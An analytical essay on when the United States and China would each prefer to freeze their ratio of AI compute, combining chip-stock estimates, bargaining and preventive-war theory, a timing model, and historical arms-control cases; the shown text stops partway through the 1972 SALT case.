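# When the United States and China would each prefer to freeze the AI compute ratio between them

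## What would a frozen compute ratio fix, and what is the ratio today?

AI compute is the processing power available to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the largest seller of those chips is Nvidia, an American company. The United States has the most AI compute, far more than China, which is second.

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit the development of AI, compute would be a natural thing to limit. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that governments can control chips more easily than algorithms or know-how, because chips are physical objects with a narrow, specialised supply chain. One way to limit compute is a freeze, an agreement to hold the compute ratio (one state's AI compute divided by its rival's) at its level on a given date.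 A state's compute share is its percentage of the two rivals' combined compute. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the leading state's share is about 91% and the other's is about 9%.

The date of a freeze matters because the ratio measured on that date sets each side's allowance for as long as the agreement lasts. If the ratio of US to Chinese compute were 10 to 1 this year and 5 to 1 some years later, signing in the later year instead of now would raise China's share of the combined total from 9% to 17%. A state that expects its share to grow therefore has a reason to delay, and its rival has a reason to hurry. Whether the United States and China are in that position depends on what the ratio is now and which way it is moving, both of which are hard to establish.

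### What a freeze would hold still

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1. A common ceiling of 10 units each would stop American growth and let China grow tenfold, which could eventually end the American lead. Ceilings at each side's present level would freeze both the ratio and the totals. Freezing only the ratio would still permit totals of 20 and 2, or 100 and 10, so it would do little by itself to slow AI down.

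A cap on the size of single training runs wouldn't limit the number of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Under a treaty that capped runs at that scale, a country with ten times as many chips could still carry out ten times as many runs and serve ten times as many users. A frozen ratio would limit each country's share of compute but not the size of its training runs, so China could move all the chips that now serve customers into one very large run. Both countries have considerable room to do this, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

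A freeze wouldn't stop AI capability from growing either. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. At that pace, after two years a fixed stock of chips could do work that would have taken eight times as many chips at the start. If both sides made the same improvements, the ratio would still reflect their relative capability, but a state that kept better methods to itself would pull ahead without adding chips. There are only rough guesses about how much time a lead in chips provides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

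### Putting unlike chips on one scale

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips (8-bit is a low-precision number format now common in AI). One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the Ascend 910B, from the Chinese company Huawei, is about a third as powerful as an H100, so three of them make about one H100e.

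These are specifications on paper. Real performance also depends on how fast a chip moves data to and from memory, on the links between chips, and on software. H100e may therefore understate the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit within US export controls (limits on sales to China of AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, equal to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has a great deal of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably the stronger chip for running models, as opposed to training them. The paper rating of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, about 77% of an H100, may instead be too high. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reports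 that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found 60% when they used it to run models.

The choice of unit can change the ratio a lot. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from Epoch's data on who owns the world's AI chips and puts China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of power. Epoch puts it at about 5%, measured in operations. This is presumably because Chinese-owned chips use more electricity per operation. Different measures of compute also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted only operations would not limit improvements in memory and chip-to-chip links, and the side with the better ones would gain from that.

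### Why the ratio drifts

A state's installed stock is the chips it already has in use. Its annual additions are the chips it gains in a year through production, imports or smuggling. When the ratio of the two states' additions differs from the ratio of their stocks, the stock ratio moves toward the additions ratio.

In a hypothetical example, the United States starts with 10 units of compute and adds 10 a year, while China starts with 1 and adds 2.

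| | US stock | Chinese stock | Ratio | Gap in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 9 |
| After 1 year | 20 | 3 | 6.7 to 1 | 17 |
| After 2 years | 30 | 5 | 6.0 to 1 | 25 |
| After 3 years | 40 | 7 | 5.7 to 1 | 33 |

After n years the ratio is (10 + 10n) / (1 + 2n), which tends to 10/2, or 5 to 1. Each year's ratio is an average of the original stock ratio (10 to 1) and the additions ratio (5 to 1), weighted by the old and new shares of China's stock. After one year China has 1 old unit and 2 new ones, so the ratio is a third of 10 plus two thirds of 5, or about 6.7 to 1. The old unit's share shrinks each year, so the original ratio has less and less effect.

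Most of the change comes in the first year, so in a case like this even a short delay gives China a much better ratio. The ratio falls faster if both states' additions grow over time. Epoch found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both states' additions grew at that rate, the ratio after three years would be 5.2 to 1 instead of 5.7 to 1.

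Although China is catching up proportionally, the absolute gap widens from 9 units to 33. The ratio is what matters for choosing the date of a freeze, because the freeze will preserve it. But a military planner worried about how many more AI agents the other side can run might reasonably care more about the gap.

The ratio could drift in either country's favour, though in the example it drifts in China's. Astral Codex Ten reports projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. With smuggling at its usual rate it would add 10 times as much, and with large direct sales of advanced American chips only about twice as much. If the United States starts with 10 times China's stock, the ratio rises in the first case, stays the same in the second and falls quickly in the third.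 If these projections are right, American policy determines which country gains by waiting.

The trend has favoured the United States, at least when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies' share has fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

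### Estimates of today's ratio

The figure of 10 to 1 is common in Washington. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimates the ratio at roughly 10 to 1, and probably between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The April 2026 essay, by Phillips-Robins and Tan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is about using a target ratio to guide how many chips to export. It defines a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, weighted by how effective each one is.

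In October 2026, Epoch AI released a newer, lower estimate based on customs records and production inside each country. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1 when compute is counted by the country it is in.

Counting by owner gives a much higher ratio. In Epoch's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025. The five American companies' 71% is close to 14 times that, and including other American owners, such as Elon Musk's xAI, would raise the ratio further. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign data centres.

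Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk includes both. He adds up four sources: legal imports (460,000 H100e), smuggled chips (452,000), Chinese-made chips (904,000) and compute rented abroad (1,026,000). The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models and got nearly the same number. The agreement gives the estimate some support, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The world total is about 20 million H100e, so if China has 2.8 million, the ratio of American to Chinese compute is at most 6 to 1, even if every other chip in the world is American.

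An older estimate of the ratio is about 5 to 1. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity*, takes it from an April 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, which estimated that the United States had 75% of total performance and China 15%. Large clusters are only part of a country's compute, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

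### How far each unknown moves the ratio

The published estimates thus run from about 5 to 1 to about 14 to 1, and a rough reconstruction shows why they differ. The American total is the five companies' 71% of 20 million H100e, or 14.2 million. The Chinese total is 2.02 million, which combines ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips with Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips. The resulting ratio is 7.0 to 1. The rows below change one assumption at a time.

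| Assumption about China's chips | Chinese stock (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.02 | 7.0 to 1 |
| No smuggled chips | 1.36 | 10.4 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips at Epoch's low estimate | 1.65 | 8.6 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips at Epoch's high estimate | 2.96 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025, not 800,000 | 1.63 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Ascend 910C counted at 60% of an H100 | 1.91 | 7.4 to 1 |
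| Foreign chips bought legally before 2024 no longer in use | 1.81 | 7.9 to 1 |
| Compute rented abroad counted as Chinese | 3.05 | 4.7 to 1 |

Smuggling alone can move the ratio anywhere from under 5 to over 10. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100e of diverted chips identified in indictments and press investigations, then scales that up to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each handles. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. A single new case can also shift an estimate. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000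 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting some $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

The dispute over how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 is at least partly about which chips to count. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, while SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated about 800,000 and the broker Bernstein 700,000. Epoch AI favors the higher estimates, largely because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail, and converts them to 530,000 H100e. It suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Until recently Huawei also used processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that advanced AI chips need. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the higher figure describes what Huawei added to China's installed stock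 in 2025, and the lower one may be the better guide to what China can add once its foreign parts run out. A negotiator who used the lower figure for the stock would understate China's compute by roughly 400,000 H100e.

Chip lifetimes have a limited effect on the ratio. Epoch assumes that chips last three to six years but doesn't explicitly deduct retired ones, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total. The table's row for older chips overstates the effect because American owners would also be retiring theirs. Smuggled chips could wear out faster because Nvidia won't service them, but ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them.

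A harder question, which better data would not settle, is whether chips that Chinese firms rent should count as Chinese. Zakaria's estimate of a million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, includes sites in Southeast Asia such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If the baseline includes such chips, it gives Beijing an allowance for hardware that an American provider could switch off. If it excludes them, Chinese developers can keep using a large pool of compute that no limit on China covers. The table counts any chips that Chinese firms rent from the five companies as American, which also favors the United States.

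Counting chips by territory and by ownership would also give different results in the Persian Gulf. CNAS describes a May 2025 deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each were equivalent to Nvidia's B200, or about 2.5 H100e, that would be 1.25 million H100e a year, more than half of China's stock in the starting case. An ownership rule would count the chips American companies bought as American, while a territorial rule would leave all of them out of the ratio because they would be in the UAE.

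Nearly all of these doubts concern the Chinese side, where errors change the ratio most. An extra million H100e on the American side would raise the starting ratio from 7.0 to 7.5, while an extra million on the Chinese side would cut it to 4.7. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule of January 2026 could let Chinese customers buy about a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 on this scale.

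The choice of counting rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of year, and two governments could agree on the date of a freeze but still disagree widely about what it would freeze. In the invented example, a year's delay moves the ratio from 10 to 6.7. Switching from Epoch's count by owner to its count by territory moves the ratio from about 14 to about 7, although the two counts also differ in date and coverage.

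Inspection from outside could narrow the range somewhat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of one large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, based on satellite images, the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. That is about 4% of China's stock in the starting case, so a full count would require estimates of many such sites and some way to find chips scattered among small ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that mistakes in estimating the ratio have effects long after analysts correct them, because chips stay in use for years. They are writing about export licences, which Washington can tighten the following year, whereas an incorrect treaty baseline would stay in place until both parties agreed to reopen it.

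## Why would a state whose share is growing prefer to wait?

Even if the United States and China agreed on how to count chips, they might want to freeze the ratio in different years. If both expected China's share of compute to grow, China could get the later date it preferred by refusing to sign before then. The United States couldn't get the earlier date on its own, because a freeze needs both signatures.

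Political scientists have studied shifting power for decades, mostly to explain why wars start. Their work is useful here because a state that expects to lose ground faces a similar choice whether it is considering war or a freeze on the compute ratio. It can act while it is still ahead, or wait and probably accept worse terms.

### Whether the rising or the declining state starts conflict

A power transition is a change in which a rising state approaches or overtakes a dominant one. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1980) argues that major wars come from a difference in growth rates between the dominant nation and its challenger. According to P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, challengers are usually states that became powerful after others had set up the international order and divided its benefits. They are dissatisfied and have reason to think they can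 match or surpass the leader. This makes the rising state look like the likelier aggressor, but the same summary also cites *The War Ledger* for the view that other states may fight to reverse a rival's gains, or the gaining state may fight to make its advantage permanent.

Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, accepts that a rapid rise may tempt the challenger to fight, but thinks its effect on the stronger, declining state matters more. His "preventive motivation" is leaders' perception that their military power is declining relative to a rising adversary's, and their fear of the consequences. It is stronger when they expect to decline quickly, to end up far behind and to face a war later anyway, and when they think they could win now with acceptable losses. The decline can be purely relative, so the United States in the earlier example would be declining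 in Levy's sense even though its compute quadruples.

Which state strikes first is poor evidence of which one preferred to wait, because a declining state may want a war and still prefer that its rival appear to start it. Levy notes that in 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly because he believed the Social Democrats would vote to fund only a defensive war.

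A window of opportunity is a period in which a state holds an advantage that it expects to lose. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera lists fluctuations in relative power among five conditions that make war more likely, and he argues elsewhere that windows are larger when conquest is easy. He also thinks four of the five conditions, including these fluctuations, are rare today, and that policymakers often wrongly believe they are present. If he's right, a government's forecast may matter more than the actual trend. Governments could easily be wrong about compute, because even today's ratio is very uncertain.

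### Why a promise from the rising state isn't enough

War is expensive, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later. In his account, the declining state may attack even if it does not fear invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

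Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Austria and Germany worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the general point that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

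Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Two states divide something valuable every year. One of them expects its chance of winning a war to rise by an amount Δ next year. War would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer its rival everything this year, plus whatever it could not take by force in later years. It can't credibly offer more than that, because once it is strong it would do better by breaking the promise. If both states care a lot about the future, the offer is too small whenever

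Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains each year by fighting now instead of after the shift, and the right side is what fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state fights when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough to make it fight. The shift also has to be fast. In Powell's model, a decline of 25 points spread over ten years would not cause a war at either level of destruction, because the rising state can make concessions along the way.

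Fearon's formula is less reassuring because it implies that very patient states could fight over almost any lasting shift. It treats the harm from war as a fixed, one-time loss to each side, which becomes trivial next to an endless future. Powell's assumption that war permanently destroys part of the prize seems more realistic for two nuclear powers. On that assumption, a gradual rise in China's share from 9% to 17% would be a weak reason for war, unless a small change in share produced a sudden change in military power.

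The commitment problem also applies to a promise to freeze later. Beijing could offer to sign a freeze in five years at today's ratio if Washington let it build freely until then. But in five years China would have the additional chips and could insist on that year's ratio, so Washington would be wise to ignore the offer. A freeze that inspectors could enforce would avoid this problem by stopping the shift in power that the declining state fears, but it would be difficult to get the rising state to accept it.

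### A model of the preferred date

A simplified model, which doesn't come from any of the works above, illustrates how the preferred date depends on the trend.

Let s(t) be a state's compute share t years from now, and let T be the year of the freeze. The state's share depends on the race until year T, then stays at s(T) permanently. Each year, the state values its share in proportion to its size, so a 20% share is worth twice as much as a 10% share. It discounts future years at a rate r, so a benefit t years away is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same benefit today. If r is 10%, a benefit five years away is worth 61% as much.

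The total value of a freeze in year T is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) s(t) dt + e^(−rT) s(T)/r.

The integral adds up the state's discounted share before the freeze. The last term is the value of keeping s(T) for ever, because one unit a year for ever is worth 1/r, or 10 units at a discount rate of 10%. Moving the freeze slightly later changes the total at the rate

V′(T) = e^(−rT) s′(T)/r,

where s′(T) is the speed at which the share is changing in year T. The level of the share drops out of this formula, because the state has the same share at that moment with or without a freeze. Delay only changes the share that it carries forward.

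Since e^(−rT) and r are always positive, a state benefits from delay when its share is rising and loses from it when its share is falling. If its share rises and then falls, the best date for a freeze is when the share peaks. The rival's share is 1 − s(t), so the rival loses exactly what the first state gains from any delay, and the first state's best date is the rival's worst.

For example, suppose a state's share rises by 2 percentage points a year for five years, from 10% to 20%, then falls by 1 point a year for five years, to 15%, and stays there. With r at 10%, the table shows the value of each freeze date, V(T), as the constant share, held from today, that would be worth the same.

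| Freeze in year | State's share at freeze | Value to the state, as a constant share | Value to the rival, as a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 14% | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 17% | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 15% | 15.5% | 84.5% |

The state does best by waiting until year 5, while its rival wants to sign immediately. A freeze at 20% is worth only 17.9% to the state because it first spends five years with a smaller share.

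If the two states have not reached an agreement by year 5, their preferences reverse. The rival expects its share to grow from 80% to 85% by year 10, so it prefers to wait until then, while the first state wants to sign at once. A government could therefore press for a freeze one year and stall a few years later without any change in its forecast or aims.

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row, and the two countries' shares would still add up to 100% without a freeze. So if both sides have the same forecast and care only about share, no freeze date makes both of them better off than continuing to race. For both to prefer a freeze, it has to offer something else, such as a lower risk of disaster or less spending on chips.

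### When the two forecasts differ

Washington and Beijing may not have the same forecast. Each can expect its own share to rise or fall, which gives four combinations.

| Washington expects the American share to | Beijing expects the Chinese share to | Preferred dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Both wait |
| Fall | Fall | Both want a freeze now |
| Fall | Rise | Washington wants a freeze now, Beijing waits |
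| Rise | Fall | Washington waits, Beijing wants a freeze now |

In the last two rows, the governments share a forecast and want opposite dates. In the first two rows, they want the same date because their forecasts differ, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

If both governments expected their own share to shrink, they could sign quickly, each believing that it had stopped its own decline. But the agreement might fall through before anyone signed it. Fearon's other explanation for war is that leaders have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Beijing knows more than Washington does about China's chip factories. If Beijing seemed eager to sign, American officials might conclude that the factories were in trouble and decide to wait. Each government would have some reason to hide how much it wanted an agreement.

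Optimism on both sides could also last a long time. Fearon writes that Russian leaders in 1904 thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence, but telling the Russians its plan would have made winning harder. Beijing would have a similar problem if its engineers had secretly found a better way to make advanced chips. Proving it might persuade Washington to accept a freeze but might also prompt new export controls.

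Mutual pessimism, where each state fears its own decline, can be dangerous. Levy suggests that France and Prussia may both have feared decline before their war of 1870, as may Russia and Japan before theirs. Two such governments would want to stop each other's growth quickly, and a freeze would appeal to them only if they thought they could verify it.

### Why a lasting freeze is harder to negotiate

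In the timing model, a state knows what it will get on each date. In practice, the two governments would also negotiate the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because better terms are then worth more.

In his main model there are two possible agreements, one better for each state. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If x is the value to the first state of its preferred agreement and y is the value to it of the other one, the prize for winning is (x − y)/r, the difference in value for ever. While they argue, the two states pay costs c₁ and c₂ per year. If they don't settle immediately, the average time until they do is

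(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Suppose one agreement gives the first state 60% of the benefits and the other gives it 40%, and each state loses the equivalent of another 10% a year while it holds out. The average delay is two years with r at 10% and four years with r at 5%. If the agreements instead give the first state 70% and 30%, the average delay with r at 10% is five years. So the states would be slow to agree on a long-lived treaty if the ratio it fixed depended heavily on the baseline.

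In Fearon's model, waiting benefits a state only if the other side gives in, but in the timing model it does so even without a concession. A state with a growing share can benefit in both ways. A state with a shrinking share could also hold out, but it loses ground each year it waits. In a version of Fearon's model where each state is unsure how much the other loses by going without agreement, he finds that the state that loses less holds out longer. In a negotiation over compute, that would usually favour the growing side.

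Fearon quotes a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles wrote that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". He thought the Soviets would have to back down first, so he was willing to pay for the arms race until they did.

The result is less certain when many compromises are possible, because bargaining theory then gives no clear answer about delay, as Fearon acknowledges. A freeze would be fairly easy to adjust, since the parties could change either the date or the permitted ratio. Fearon also expects no serious bargaining when states think an agreement would be unenforceable. So if the two governments go a long time without discussing a compute treaty, the reason could be that they doubt they could verify compliance, rather than that either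 is waiting for a better ratio.

### Where the timing model could mislead

Washington and Beijing may not care equally about share. If Washington cared twice as much about each point of share, its gains and losses from delay would double, but its preferred date would stay the same. The difference would mainly affect what one side might offer the other to accept an early freeze.

When a state prefers to freeze can also depend on its goal. If a freeze fixed each state's total compute as well as the ratio, a state that cared only about how much compute it had would gain from waiting as long as it was still building. A rival with the same goal would too, so both could prefer a later date whatever happened to the ratio. Relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival, would hardly matter.

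Concern about relative gains need not rule out a freeze. Fearon's 1998 article distinguishes arguing over who gets more from fearing that the other side will later use its gains for extortion. That fear blocks an agreement only if the states can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. If compute were a good measure of power, a frozen ratio might preserve it, and a state could then object to the date of the freeze without objecting to the freeze itself.

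In the model, every point of share is also equally valuable. But a state might care mainly about reaching some threshold, such as enough compute to gain a decisive military advantage or to prevent the other side from gaining one. If the growing state in the worked example cared only about having at least 15%, it would accept a freeze at any time after reaching that level, two and a half years in, instead of holding out for the peak in year 5. Its rival would want to sign before the state reached 15%. If the threshold were 25%, the state would never reach it and wouldn't care when the freeze happened.

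Conflict is also more likely when there is a threshold at which the odds of victory change suddenly. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. The states never fight if each small concession changes the odds only slightly. They may fight over something like a mountain pass, because giving it up changes the odds suddenly. In Powell's own version, the sudden change must be at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. We don't know whether compute has such a threshold, and governments might act on a guess.

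Leaders who discount the future heavily should care less about when the freeze happens. In the example, waiting until the peak is worth 7.9 points of constant share at a discount rate of 10%, but only 3.7 points at 50%. Year 5 is still the best date at the higher rate, but a modest drawback to delay could outweigh the benefit. Tingley makes a related point that the more a state values the future, the more reason it has to choose a damaging war over a later period of weakness.

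If a state's share will fall before it rises, discounting can also change when the state prefers to freeze the ratio. Suppose the share falls by 1 point a year for four years and then rises by 1 point a year for eight. Waiting all twelve years leaves the state 4 points above its starting share. Waiting is worthwhile if the discount rate is below about 12%, but above that the state should sign today. A country that can't import enough chips now but is building its own factories might face a choice like this. The discount rate depends on leaders' patience and also on how certain the future benefits are, which Fearon notes can be reduced by elections, unstable governments and unexpected events.

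### What a declining state can do instead

A state that expects its share to fall, and can't get its rival to agree to a freeze, can try to change the trend. Levy mentions domestic revival as one alternative to preventive war. He thinks it works better over the long term and may appeal most when the immediate threat is small. For compute, revival would mean building faster. He also considers alliances, but expects great powers to distrust them as a long-term solution. Alliances often don't last, and they don't slow the rival's growth.

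A state may find it easier to slow its rival's growth than to speed up its own. In the earlier example, the United States could keep the ratio at 10 to 1 by doubling its own additions from 10 units a year to 20, or by halving China's from 2 to 1. This helps explain why export controls might appeal to a leading state even if they didn't increase its own compute. If the controls worked well enough, the leader would no longer expect its share to fall, and so would no longer be in a hurry to freeze the ratio.

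Preventive attack is the most dangerous alternative. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, finds that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. He argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. This is somewhat reassuring if the United States is the declining side, although it may not rule out smaller attacks. Levy counts Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s as preventive, and suggests that limited attacks may be more common when leaders don't think a larger war is inevitable.

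The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops such a system. Under Powell's condition, that risk is plausible if a government expects superintelligence to give its rival a sudden and overwhelming advantage, but much less so if AI increases military power gradually. Levy expects a state with an enormous lead over a weak but growing rival to feel less need to act, so the present ratio also suggests that an American attack is less likely, at least as far as compute goes.

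The possibility of attack could still give a rising state a reason to sign early. Fearon points out that such a state may choose to limit its own strength if this keeps its rival from attacking. China would then be comparing today's ratio with a future in which the United States had tried to stop China's growth by other means, and the larger share it expected from waiting would be worth less.

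## Did earlier arms limits follow this pattern?

If the timing model is right, governments should have delayed arms limits when they were gaining ground and hurried to agree on them when they were losing it. Four cases test this: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US-Soviet missile freeze of 1972, the failure to ban multiple warheads in the same talks, and the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. The model fits the test pause well and the missile freeze fairly well. It fits the naval treaty badly, because the country with the most to gain from waiting proposed the limit.

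### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval power. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that everyone stop building them immediately. The United States would scrap 15 capital ships under construction and 15 older ones, and the navies would keep roughly their existing proportions. Five countries signed the treaty on 6 February 1922 (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, H.M. Stationery Office, 1924). It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

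Japan had wanted a 10:7 ratio between the American fleet and its own, which would have given it 367,500 tons, 52,500 more than it received. That was equal to one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted. The difference mattered because Japanese planners thought they needed at least 70% of American strength to defend against a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the US Navy's assessment was much the same, and the American delegation insisted on 60% for that reason.

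The industrial trend favoured the United States. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later commanded Japan's fleet, had served at the embassy in Washington and seen American factories. He thought the Americans could outbuild Japan by more than 5 to 3, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty*, so he wanted Japan to stay in the treaty. Under the timing model, therefore, Japan should have wanted an early freeze and the United States a late one.

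But American factories would only build warships if Congress paid for them. Senator William Borah was leading a campaign in Congress for negotiated cuts, and Hughes had reason to doubt that he would get the money to use America's advantage. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Hughes expected Congress to refuse peacetime funding for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. He accepted Japan's request to limit fortifications in the western Pacific because he didn't expect to get those bases anyway. The timing of a limit therefore depends on how much a state is expected to build, which can be much less than it could build.

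Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, overruled naval officers who protested against the lower ratio. 1914-1918-online gives his reasons as good relations with the United States and the state of Japan's finances. He also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return for accepting the ratio, he got the limit on fortifications, which became Article XIX. The American and British navies had to cover more than one ocean and would now have no strong bases near Japan, so Japan was dominant in its own region with only three-fifths of the tonnage.

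Japan probably couldn't have got more by holding out, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Katō had permission to settle for 60%. He did win an argument about the baseline. Hughes's plan would have scrapped the new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted it was complete and kept it. In exchange, the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two.

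The limits on capital ships held for more than a decade, although the navies soon began competing in cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty left unlimited. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. It wanted equality, and its delegates walked out of a conference in London in January 1936 when they couldn't get it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were unalarmed because they were convinced they could win a building race. If Japanese leaders also expected to gain from a race, this was a case of mutual optimism, in which neither side wants a freeze.

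Japan's forecast is only part of the explanation, however. American industry was still much larger than Japan's, and in 1934 Congress had authorised the navy to build all the ships the treaties allowed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Japan and Germany. The officers whom Katō had overruled thought the inferior ratio was humiliating as well as dangerous, and by the 1930s their side was in charge.

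### Missile launchers, 1972

The missile freeze fits the model better. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' nuclear missiles and bombers at their existing levels. The Soviet Union was well behind and objected partly because a freeze would keep it there. By the end of the decade, the United States still wanted a freeze, but it was now losing ground because it had stopped adding missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) while the Soviets were adding them quickly.

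University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, tried to get a freeze. On 9 January 1971 he privately offered the Soviet ambassador an agreement on missile defences if the Soviets kept working on limits for offensive weapons and neither side started any new intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the meantime. The talks, known as SALT, produced two agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences indefinitely. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze missile launchers for five years but let both sides finish those under construction.

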